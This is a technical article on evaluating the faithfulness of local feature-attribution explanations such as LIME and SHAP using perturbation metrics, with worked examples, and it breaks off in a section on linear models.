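# Evaluating the faithfulness of local explanations across neural networks, tree ensembles and probabilistic models

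## Local explanations and perturbation metrics

A machine-learning model takes a list of features and returns a prediction. Large models compute their predictions using millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why a model made a particular prediction by reading them. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce a local explanation, an account of why a model gave a particular output for one input. These explanations can be wrong, so researchers usually test them by changing the features that the explanation names, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes.

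Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The record is the input, and its entries, such as sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue, are the features. The prediction is based on a number called the model score. This might be the probability of flu, say 0.8, or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of flu to the probability of no flu. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a price, the score is the predicted value.

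"Why Should I Trust You?" gives an example of an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as reasons for a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. An explanation that gives every feature a number for how much it counts for or against the prediction is called a feature attribution. A rationale only picks out a set of important features. People often turn a feature attribution into a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest numbers.

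### How attribution methods work

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random subsets of the features switched off and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving each copy weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local. Closer copies therefore count for more. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution, and LIME limits how many can be nonzero so that a person can understand them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

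SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Here the players are the features and the payout is the prediction. Start with nothing known about the patient, reveal the features one at a time, and note how the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change it brings, averaged over all possible orders:

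$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes them as each feature's contribution to the change from the average prediction to the actual outcome.

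The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so exact computation quickly becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with a LIME-style regression and assumes that the features are independent; Tree SHAP is a version for tree-based models. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the theorem behind the method's reputation: among additive attributions, only the Shapley value has three properties that Lundberg and Lee list as desirable. The theorem does not specify how to define $v(S)$. An analyst can fill in the missing features from a reference distribution or condition on the known ones, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent.

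Gradient methods take the derivative of the model's score with respect to each feature, which measures how steeply the score changes when that feature changes a little. Some variants multiply the derivative by the feature's value, average it over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), or average it along a straight line from a reference input to the real one (Integrated Gradients). All of them need access to the model's gradients, whereas LIME and SHAP only need its outputs. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) caution that a derivative shows which changes to a picture would raise or lower the network's score for "car", not which parts of the picture contribute to its current score.

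Occlusion, the most direct approach, replaces one feature with a fixed value, such as zero or a grey patch, and takes the fall in the model's score as that feature's importance. A permutation method replaces the feature with values drawn at random from other records and averages the change in score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks to hide many regions of an image at once, and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible.

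These methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly from the road, a faithful explanation will highlight the road and will therefore score lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

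Measurements also show that a more convincing explanation can be less faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects texts in which people marked the words that justify the right answer. On film reviews, ranking words by a network's attention weights, which it uses to combine the words, matched the human marks better than LIME's ranking did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), so people would have found the attention ranking more convincing. Yet removing the top-ranked words lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.129 under attention and 0.187 under LIME, which means the attention ranking was the worse guide to what the network used.

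Accuracy is a property of the model, so an explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong or is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A faithful explanation is useful here because it exposes a flaw that the classifier's high accuracy hides.

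### Three groups of metrics

A perturbation metric summarizes the results of changing features as a number. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that definitions of faithfulness for attributions vary considerably in form but generally measure how the output changes along the dimensions that the explanation marks as important. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight of the best-known metrics into three groups.

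In the formulas below, $x$ is the input, $s$ the model score, $\phi$ an attribution and $R$ a rationale. $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest attributions. $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x_S$ is the input with only those features kept. For a classifier, $s$ is the score of the class predicted for the original input, even if the model would label an altered input differently. Most models cannot handle missing features, so the evaluator must choose a removal rule that specifies what replaces them. That choice and the other conditions for using these metrics need separate discussion.

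**Correspondence.** In the first group, the attribution has to predict the changes in the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, draw a perturbation $I$ at random, subtract it from the input, and compare the actual change in the score with the change that the attribution implies:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

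The result is the infidelity, an average squared error, so lower is better. The distribution of the perturbation $I$ largely determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the perturbations are very small changes to one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, multiplying each weight in the best explanation by its feature's value gives the occlusion scores. With a particular weighting over subsets of features, the same multiplication gives the Shapley values.

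Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead. They fix a subset size, draw random subsets $S$ of that size, set those features to baseline values, and correlate the fall in the score with the sum of the attributions:

$$\mathrm{FC}=\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

This faithfulness correlation does not depend on the attribution's scale. An attribution ten times too large scores as well as the correct one, but it scores very badly on infidelity.

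**Dependence.** Metrics in the second group ask whether disturbing the named features moves the output. Comprehensiveness, from DeYoung and colleagues, is the simplest:

$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

A high value means that removing the rationale lowered the model's confidence. A negative value means that confidence rose, which would be strange if the rationale were the reason for the prediction.

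The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, extends the idea to a whole ranking. Samek and colleagues removed the regions of an image one after another, most important first, and averaged the fall in the score over the steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S_k})\big]$$

They then averaged over all the images in the data set. The sum is divided by $L+1$ because it includes step 0, where the fall is zero because nothing has been removed yet. A good ranking produces large falls early, and these carry over into the later steps. For texts of very different lengths, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead of a fixed number, and give the average the same name.

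The prediction gap on important features, PGI, comes from Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*. It adds random noise to the top features in place of deleting them, and it counts movement in either direction:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|s(x)-s(x')|\,\big],\qquad x' = x \text{ with noise on the features in } S_k$$

Averaging over several values of $k$ gives a single figure, for which higher is better.

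**Retained support and invariance.** The last group turns the question round. Either the named features must be enough to support the output on their own, or the other features must make no difference. Sufficiency, again from DeYoung and colleagues, keeps the rationale and deletes everything else:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x_R)$$

Despite its name, a low value is the good one: it means that the score hardly fell. The insertion metric of Petsiuk and colleagues does the same for a ranking. It starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of importance, and takes the area under the curve of the rising score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) has a convenient discrete form:

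$$\mathrm{INS}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}s(x_{S_k})$$

A higher AOPC is better. The deletion metric averages the score that remains as the pixels are removed, so lower is better. With the same steps and removal rule, it ranks explanations exactly as AOPC does, because the remaining and lost scores always add up to $s(x)$.

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is computed like PGI, but with noise added to every feature outside $S_k$, so a smaller change in the prediction is better. There is some evidence against both metrics. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) tested them on models designed to fool LIME and SHAP. PGU failed to distinguish genuine explanations from spurious ones 7 times out of 10, and PGI failed 3 times out of 10.

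### A worked example

Suppose a model with three features computes $f=3a+b+0c$, and we want to explain its output at the input (1, 1, 1), where $f=4$. We remove a feature by setting it to zero. From the formula, the correct explanation is that $a$ contributes 3, $b$ contributes 1 and $c$ contributes nothing.

Removing the features in the order $a$, $b$, $c$ takes the output from 4 to 1, 0 and 0. The cumulative drops are 3, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.67. In the reverse order, the drops are 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.67. Samek and colleagues' formula also includes the zero step, which gives means of 2.75 and 1.25. Both orders end with an output of 0, so the means differ only because the output falls sooner in the first order.

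For infidelity, let each perturbation remove one of the three features, with equal probability. The attribution (3, 1, 0) predicts drops of 3, 1 and 0, which match the actual drops, so its infidelity is 0. The reversed attribution (0, 1, 3) is off by 3 on both $a$ and $c$, so its infidelity is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. For sufficiency, we keep only the feature each attribution ranks highest. The first attribution keeps $a$, which gives an output of 3, a loss of 1, while the reversed one keeps $c$, which gives an output of 0, a loss of 4.

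The table adds the remaining metrics and a third attribution, (30, 10, 0), which has the right order and proportions but is ten times too large. The gap metrics use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every metric that needs a rationale uses only the top feature as the rationale.

| Metric | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) | (30, 10, 0) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0 | 6 | 270 | lower |
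| Faithfulness correlation, one feature at a time | 1 | −0.93 | 1 | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | 3 | 0 | 3 | higher |
| Mean drop, without the zero step | 3.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 | higher |
| PGI | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | higher |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 4 | 1 | lower |
| Insertion | 3.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 | higher |
| PGU | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 | lower |

All eight metrics score the correct attribution better than the reversed one, but their results differ for the inflated one. Infidelity scores it far worse than the reversed attribution (270 against 6, where lower is better), even though the reversed attribution ranks a feature with no effect as the most important. The other seven metrics give the inflated attribution a perfect score. Neither result is wrong, because the inflated numbers are unsuitable for forecasting how much the output will change but can still be used to decide which features to examine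 first.

### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues account for such splits by breaking each metric into three choices. The first is the set of comparisons: which altered inputs does the evaluator run? Then comes the assessment, the response of the model that counts in the explanation's favour. The last is the aggregation, the rule that combines many assessments into one number. In their notation,

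$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ generates the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates. They rewrote all eight metrics in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both average the fall in the score and differ only in which inputs they compare. PGI alters the top-ranked features, as AOPC does, but it uses noise and ignores the sign of the resulting change. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare the change predicted from the attribution with the observed change, but infidelity uses mean squared error and faithfulness correlation uses a correlation. The scheme covers tests that vary the input and leave the model unchanged, so it excludes procedures that retrain the model after removing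 features.

Shanklin and colleagues mainly show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' ranking of the same two explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot reverse each other's ranking in the three-feature model above, because its score is a sum of separate contributions, so removing a group of features subtracts exactly what that group adds when it is the only one kept. The proof therefore needs features that interact, and they built a small example with four.

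The model has four features, each on or off. The explained input has all four on and scores 20. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, respectively. With only two features on, the score is 1 for {1, 2}, 7 for {2, 3}, 6 for {3, 4} and 5 for {1, 4}. With only one on, the score is 0. Switching a feature on never lowers the score, so the model is not unusual, and dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities. The rationale is always the top two features.

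| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner. Attribution A has zero infidelity because it gives exactly how much the model's output drops when each feature is removed. Removing feature 1 causes the largest drop, but features 1 and 2 alone produce almost no output, so A comes last on sufficiency. C wins on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2.

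*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found a similar pattern with real images: deletion favours explanations that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which bring in secondary information sooner. RISE did best on insertion, and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper recommends deletion on the grounds that its altered images stay closer to the original. That is a fair argument, but it also favours the paper's own method.

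Measurement error cannot explain the reversed rankings in the four-feature case, because every score there is exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure different quantities because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of features does not specify what it should be accurate about. One person may read "sneezing, headache" as a claim that the diagnosis depends on those symptoms, and another as a claim that those symptoms would have been enough for the diagnosis without the rest of the record. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as the reference value that stands in for a missing feature, may be partly a matter of measurement technique.

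On this view, the choice of metric depends on how the explanation will be used, for example in the notices that lenders send to people they turn down. A doctor faces the same choice with the flu prediction. If the doctor worries that someone entered the headache by mistake, the relevant metric is comprehensiveness, which tests whether the prediction survives when the headache is removed. If the rest of the record is unreliable and the doctor trusts only the two symptoms, the relevant metric is sufficiency.

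## What a perturbation metric requires

To be useful for a given model, a perturbation metric needs an explanation method that runs on the model and returns something an evaluator can score. In *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, Naretto, Bodria and colleagues ran five methods on logistic regression and on two kinds of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. All five worked on every model, but only the three attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and DALEX, got a score for how well their numbers matched the effect of removing features. Anchors and LORE got no such score because they return a rule, such as "no education beyond high school and no capital gains", and a rule does not rank its conditions. Tree SHAP's numbers are easy to score, but it runs only on trees.

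In the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues, a perturbation metric needs only two numbers from the model for each comparison, the score at the original input and the score at the altered one. In principle, it can therefore be used with any class of model that returns a score. The class still determines which explanation methods can run and how the output responds when features change.

### One number, with the class held fixed

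The evaluator needs to measure the same quantity at every altered input. Suppose a model gives flu a probability of 0.6, a cold 0.3 and an allergy 0.1, and removing the headache changes these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The top probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, but the probability of flu, the prediction being explained, has fallen by 0.5.

An evaluator can easily read the wrong number as the model score. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven "decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The software that runs them also returns a "confidence" value, which turned out to be the top probability rescaled, so it follows whichever answer is most probable. An earlier version of the software used a different formula. For the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula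 gives 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. An evaluator who used this value as the model score would have got different results after the software update, even though the model had not changed.

The rest of the request must also stay fixed. Delaunay found that asking two questions in one request, instead of separately, changed 15.2% of one model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

For regression models, Shanklin and colleagues point out that metrics which count falls in the score also require the evaluator to decide which direction of change counts in the explanation's favour, since a high predicted house price is not "support" for anything. PGI avoids this because it ignores the sign of the change. A model that writes text or predicts a whole distribution has no single score until the evaluator chooses one, such as the probability of one word or the mean of the distribution.

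### An explanation in the right form

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require only a rationale, but competing rationales should contain the same number of features, because a rationale that includes every feature gets a perfect sufficiency score without explaining anything. AOPC, insertion, PGI and PGU require a ranking of features, and the evaluator has to decide whether to rank them by signed or absolute attribution value.

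For a model that computes $3a+b-2c$, the contributions at the input (1, 1, 1) are 3, 1 and −2. The top two features are therefore $a$ and $b$ by signed value, but $a$ and $c$ by absolute value. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero lowers the output by 4, while setting $a$ and $c$ to zero lowers it by only 1, so the signed ranking scores higher on comprehensiveness. The absolute ranking scores higher on PGI (0.29 against 0.25, with noise of standard deviation 0.1), because the output is more sensitive to $c$ than to $b$. Someone who ranks by absolute value and then scores with comprehensiveness will penalise a correct attribution.

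Infidelity has stricter requirements. It multiplies the attribution by the perturbation, so the attribution must be signed and in units of output per unit of feature. SHAP values are not in those units. Suppose a model adds 2,000 to a house's price per square metre, and a house has 100 square metres when the average is 80. SHAP attributes 40,000 to area. If the perturbation removes 10 square metres, the model's price falls by 20,000, but multiplying the SHAP value by 10 gives a fall of 400,000.

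Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, convert SHAP values into weights by dividing each one by the feature's distance from its background value:

$$w_i=\frac{\phi_i}{x_i-\mu_i}$$

Here that gives 40,000/20 = 2,000, which is right. The formula has no answer for a house of exactly average size.

### A removal rule that suits the data

For a numerical column in a table, an evaluator can substitute the mean, add noise or use a value from another record. Adding noise makes no sense for a category such as marital status, so evaluators usually substitute another category, sampled according to how often each one occurs in the data.

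Perturbing text usually means deleting a word or replacing it with a mask symbol. Delaunay deleted words by default, because the mask symbol was new to most of the models tested. Switching to the mask lowered comprehensiveness. For images, Naretto and colleagues replaced pixels with black ones, but warned that black may not represent missing information, since a black patch can itself be a visible object.

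For time series, the choice of perturbation rule can change what a metric tests. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, explained a network that labels heartbeats as normal or abnormal from 140 measurements each. They altered heartbeats in three ways: around the heartbeat's own values, around a typical heartbeat of the same class, and around a typical heartbeat of the opposite class. Moving an abnormal heartbeat towards a normal one tests which segments separate the two classes, whereas adding noise around the original tests whether small disturbances matter. They prefer using typical heartbeats because this separates the explanation methods more clearly, although a test can do that and still rank the methods in the wrong order.

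Lending raises the same choice of reference. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a method from researchers at Wells Fargo that explains a refusal by replacing the applicant's values with those of an approved profile. The researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know what separated them from approval, not from an excellent record.

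All of these rules can create inputs unlike the training data, a problem that is especially serious for neural networks.

### Comparable feature scales

Noise of a fixed size can be a large change in one column and a negligible one in another. Suppose a loan model's log-odds are $0.05 \times \text{age} + 0.00004 \times \text{income}$, with standard deviations of 12 years for age and 30,000 dollars for income. A change of one standard deviation moves the log-odds by 0.6 for age and 1.2 for income, so income matters twice as much across typical applicants.

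Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the raw columns changes age by about a month and income by about ten cents. PGI is then 0.004 when age is the top feature and 0.000003 when income is, so an explanation that ranks age first scores higher. If the analyst first divides each column by its standard deviation, PGI is 0.05 for age and 0.10 for income, so an explanation that ranks income first scores higher. The gradient also depends on the scale of the columns, and the raw gradient is larger for age. LIME's usual procedure for tables avoids this problem by scaling the noise to each feature's spread in the training data.

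The size of a "feature" also matters. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions over pixels, image regions, words and word fragments are comparable only if the analyst states how one kind of feature maps onto another. A language model may split the blood pressure reading "68/40" into several pieces, and deleting one piece is a different test from deleting the whole reading. In Delaunay's experiments, the choice of feature size changed the results by at most 0.03.

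### The same output scale for explanation and test

Many classifiers compute log-odds and convert them to a probability with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. A fall in log-odds from 6 to 4 takes the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a change of 0.016. A fall from 1 to −1 is the same size in log-odds, but it takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, a change of 0.46, about thirty times as large.

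For one input and one removal, the two scales rank explanations identically, because lower log-odds always mean a lower probability. Averages are another matter. In this example, two methods each name a feature to remove for two patients:

| | Patient 1 (log-odds 6) | Patient 2 (log-odds 1) | Mean fall in log-odds | Mean fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | falls to 2 | falls to 0 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
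| Method B | falls to 4 | falls to −1 | 2.0 | 0.24 |

Method A can score better than method B in log-odds but worse in probability. This can happen even within a single input, because AOPC averages over removal steps.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Analysts often correct an overconfident classifier by dividing all its log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 3 leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged, but a fall in log-odds from 6 to 4 becomes a fall from 2 to 1.33, and the change in probability grows from 0.016 to 0.089. A difference in comprehensiveness between two models may therefore reflect only a difference in their confidence.

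Infidelity is not a valid measure of faithfulness if the attribution and the measured output are on different scales. An attribution of 2 in log-odds is correct for a fall from 6 to 4. If the evaluator measures probability instead, the observed fall is 0.016 and the squared error is 3.9. An attribution of zero, which would mean that the feature has no effect, has a squared error of only 0.0002.

Delaunay tested the effect of scale on real models by running Kernel SHAP once on probabilities and once on log-odds, then scoring both sets of attributions on both scales. For all six decision models in this test, each version scored slightly better on its own scale. For the smallest Qwen-based model, comprehensiveness measured in probability was 0.541 for the probability version and 0.527 for the log-odds version. Measured in log-odds, it was 3.98 and 4.02, respectively. None of these differences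 was statistically significant, so the mismatch in scale did little harm to rankings on average.

The choice between probabilities and log-odds can matter for individual predictions. One emergency note described sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Removing any one word changed the probability by less than 0.01, because the other signs of stroke remained. Ranking words by these changes put "minutes" first and "glasses" third. Kernel SHAP, which removes words in groups, did better, and its log-odds version ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest. However, log-odds become extreme as a probability approaches zero. On yes-or-no questions where the model was less certain, the log-odds version had a lower comprehensiveness score than the probability version (0.497 against 0.563).

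### What to report

Because so many choices affect the result, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, whose values add up to the prediction or to its difference from a reference. Their example uses Tree SHAP to explain a credit model.

| Item | What to state | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
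| 2 | Features, grouping and display | 14 columns |
| 3 | Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4 | Meaning of an absent feature | Values from the baseline records, ignoring correlations |
| 5 | Path or sampling scheme | Tree SHAP's exact calculation |
| 6 | Mathematical properties | Includes adding up to the prediction difference |
| 7 | Approximation and randomness | No sampling error |
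| 8 | Sanity check | Attributions change when the model is randomised |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 with noise of 0.1 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71 |

The checklist covers the explanation more thoroughly than it covers the test. Item 9 requires a metric but not the metric's own removal rule, feature scale or output scale. Without the feature scale, readers can't tell whether an infidelity of 0.012 is good, because noise of 0.1 might mean a tenth of a standard deviation or, for income in dollars, ten cents. The example also omits the stability figure that item 9 requires.

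### Which methods run on which models

The table separates the two questions posed at the start of this section. "Values" means numbers that the infidelity metric can use, after the conversion described above if the method returns contributions instead of weights.

| Method | Linear models, naive Bayes | Tree ensembles | Neural networks with open weights | Any model that only returns scores | What a perturbation metric can score |
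|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | runs | runs | runs | runs | ranking, values |
| Kernel SHAP | runs | runs | runs | runs | ranking, values |
| Permutation | runs | runs | runs | runs | ranking, values |
| Gradients | runs on numerical features | no | runs | no | ranking, values |
| Integrated Gradients | runs on numerical features | no | runs | no | ranking, values |
| Tree SHAP | no | runs | no | no | ranking, values |
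| Attention | no | no | only with attention layers | no | ranking |
| Rules | runs | runs | runs | runs | set of named features |
| Counterfactuals | runs | runs | runs | runs | set of changed features |
| Examples | runs | runs | runs | runs | nothing |

A counterfactual is a similar input that gets a different prediction, and an example-based explanation points to a similar known case. Gradients fail on trees because a tree's output is flat between its thresholds. The infidelity metric can't be used on attention weights because they have no sign and are not in units of the output. Once the evaluator has picked a single number to explain, a model that predicts a distribution belongs in the column for the type of model that computes the distribution.

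A method that "runs" can still be slow. Kernel SHAP with 512 altered texts took 13 to 54 seconds per explanation on Delaunay's faster decision models and 290 seconds on a slower one.

### Explanations without feature scores

Treating a rule as a rationale, by keeping only the features it names, would discard the thresholds, which are most of the rule's content. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, test the whole rule instead. In their example, a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" because it "contains a zebra". If the explanation is good, other photographs with that explanation should get the same label. So should other photographs that contain a zebra, even if their own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

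Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label, $e(x)$ for the explanation and $\mu$ for the distribution of inputs that the model meets in practice. The two measures, called consistency and sufficiency, are

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big]$$

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\big]$$

Dasgupta and colleagues average consistency and sufficiency over inputs to score a whole explanation method. They acknowledge that other researchers use both terms differently. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, measure sufficiency by deleting everything in an input except the part the explanation selects. Dasgupta and colleagues' measures run the model only on real inputs, so they need no removal rule.

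Suppose an analyst explains a lender's model by fitting a small decision tree to its decisions on 100 applicants. The tree has two leaves. Of the 60 applicants with an income of at least 30,000, the model approves 54 and refuses 6. Of the 40 with a lower income, it approves 10 and refuses 30. Each applicant's explanation is the rule for their leaf. For an approved applicant in the first leaf, 54 of 60 applicants with the same explanation have the same outcome, so both measures are 0.9. For a refused applicant in that leaf, they are 0.1. The average over everyone is

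$$0.6\,(0.9^2+0.1^2)+0.4\,(0.25^2+0.75^2)=0.742$$

Consistency and sufficiency are equal here because every applicant satisfies exactly one rule. If the tree were the lender's actual model, each leaf would contain a single decision and both measures would be 1.

Consistency and sufficiency differ when rules overlap. Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors to explain why a model predicted a low income for a 38-year-old farm worker in census data. The method gave the same rule to 2,364 people, all with a low predicted income, so consistency was 1. But the rule was true of 7,438 people, and the model predicted a low income for 7,049 of them, so sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter setting gave a narrower rule, true of only 1,690 people, with a sufficiency of 0.98.

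Feature attributions fit this framework less well, because it is often unclear when one person's attribution is "true of" another. Consistency still applies, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so identical values imply identical predictions. LIME is not, and they show two inputs with opposite labels for which it returns the same weights. The SHAP result is weaker than it sounds, because shuffling the values among the wrong features would leave the total unchanged and consistency still perfect.

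Another practical obstacle is that explanations may never repeat, which leaves nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every input gets a unique explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores 0.5. Their estimator counts unique explanations as failures. On the census data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02 with the original values, 0.95 after rounding them to one decimal place, and 0.15 when only the ranking was kept. These estimates depend as much on the rounding as on SHAP. Which method is most consistent can also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent method in one and SHAP in the other.

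### The fidelity of a local surrogate

LIME produces a small linear model as well as a ranking, so an evaluator can also test whether this surrogate makes the same predictions as the original model near the input being explained. Amparore and colleagues include this test, which they call local fidelity, in LEAF, their software for evaluating linear explanations. LEAF generates artificial neighbours by adding noise to the input, runs both models on them, and measures how well the labels agree using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

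Local fidelity is measured without removing the features that the explanation ranks highest, so it tests the surrogate as a whole and not the order of its weights. It also favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood that the metric uses, whereas SHAP compares the input with background values that may be far away. In one LEAF example, a random forest used ten features to predict whether someone was a frequent caffeine user. When each explanation kept four features, LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP had 0.375.

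Other LEAF measures reversed that result. Local concordance is one minus the gap between the outputs of the surrogate and the original model at the explained input, with a minimum of zero. SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME 0.78. SHAP would have scored 1 with all ten features, but its top four accounted for an output of only 0.67, compared with the forest's 0.72. SHAP also did better on prescriptivity, which measures how close the original model is to changing class when the input is moved to the point where the surrogate predicts a change.

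Local fidelity depends on the model as much as on the explanation method. Across six types of classifier on the same data, Amparore and colleagues found high fidelity only for linear and logistic models and, with LIME, for random forests. Fidelity was poor for a neural network and a support vector machine with both explanation methods. A low value can mean that the surrogate is bad, or that no linear function fits the model near that input.

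High local fidelity does not guarantee a good ranking of features either. On census data with logistic regression, Naretto and colleagues found that LIME's surrogate matched the model's labels with an accuracy of 0.98, against 0.61 for SHAP. When they removed features one at a time and correlated the effect with the attributions, LIME scored 0.10 and SHAP 0.38, although both scores varied widely between records. If few neighbours cross the model's decision boundary, a surrogate that always predicts the same class will match almost every label, whatever weights it gives to the features.

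## Linear models and naive Bayes

Perturbation metrics measure how a model responds when features change, but they do not identify the correct explanation. Some simple models compute their score by adding one term per feature, so each term is that feature's ground-truth contribution. An evaluator can run LIME or SHAP on such a model as a black box and compare the results with the known contributions.

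*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) proposed this check for two classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, and tried it on 20 datasets. The same team later added linear regression and extended the study to 40 datasets. LIME and SHAP did well on linear regression but often did badly on the classifiers. Some of the low scores may come from the check itself, because the algebra of these models shows that a correct SHAP explanation can rank features differently from the formula.

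### Contributions in the formula

Linear regression predicts a quantity by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

$$f(x)=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

The contribution of feature $j$ is $w_jx_j$, and the intercept $w_0$ belongs to no feature. Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum for the log-odds of a class, so its contributions are also $w_jx_j$, in units of log-odds. The probability is not a sum of separate terms, so the team used LIME and SHAP to explain the log-odds.

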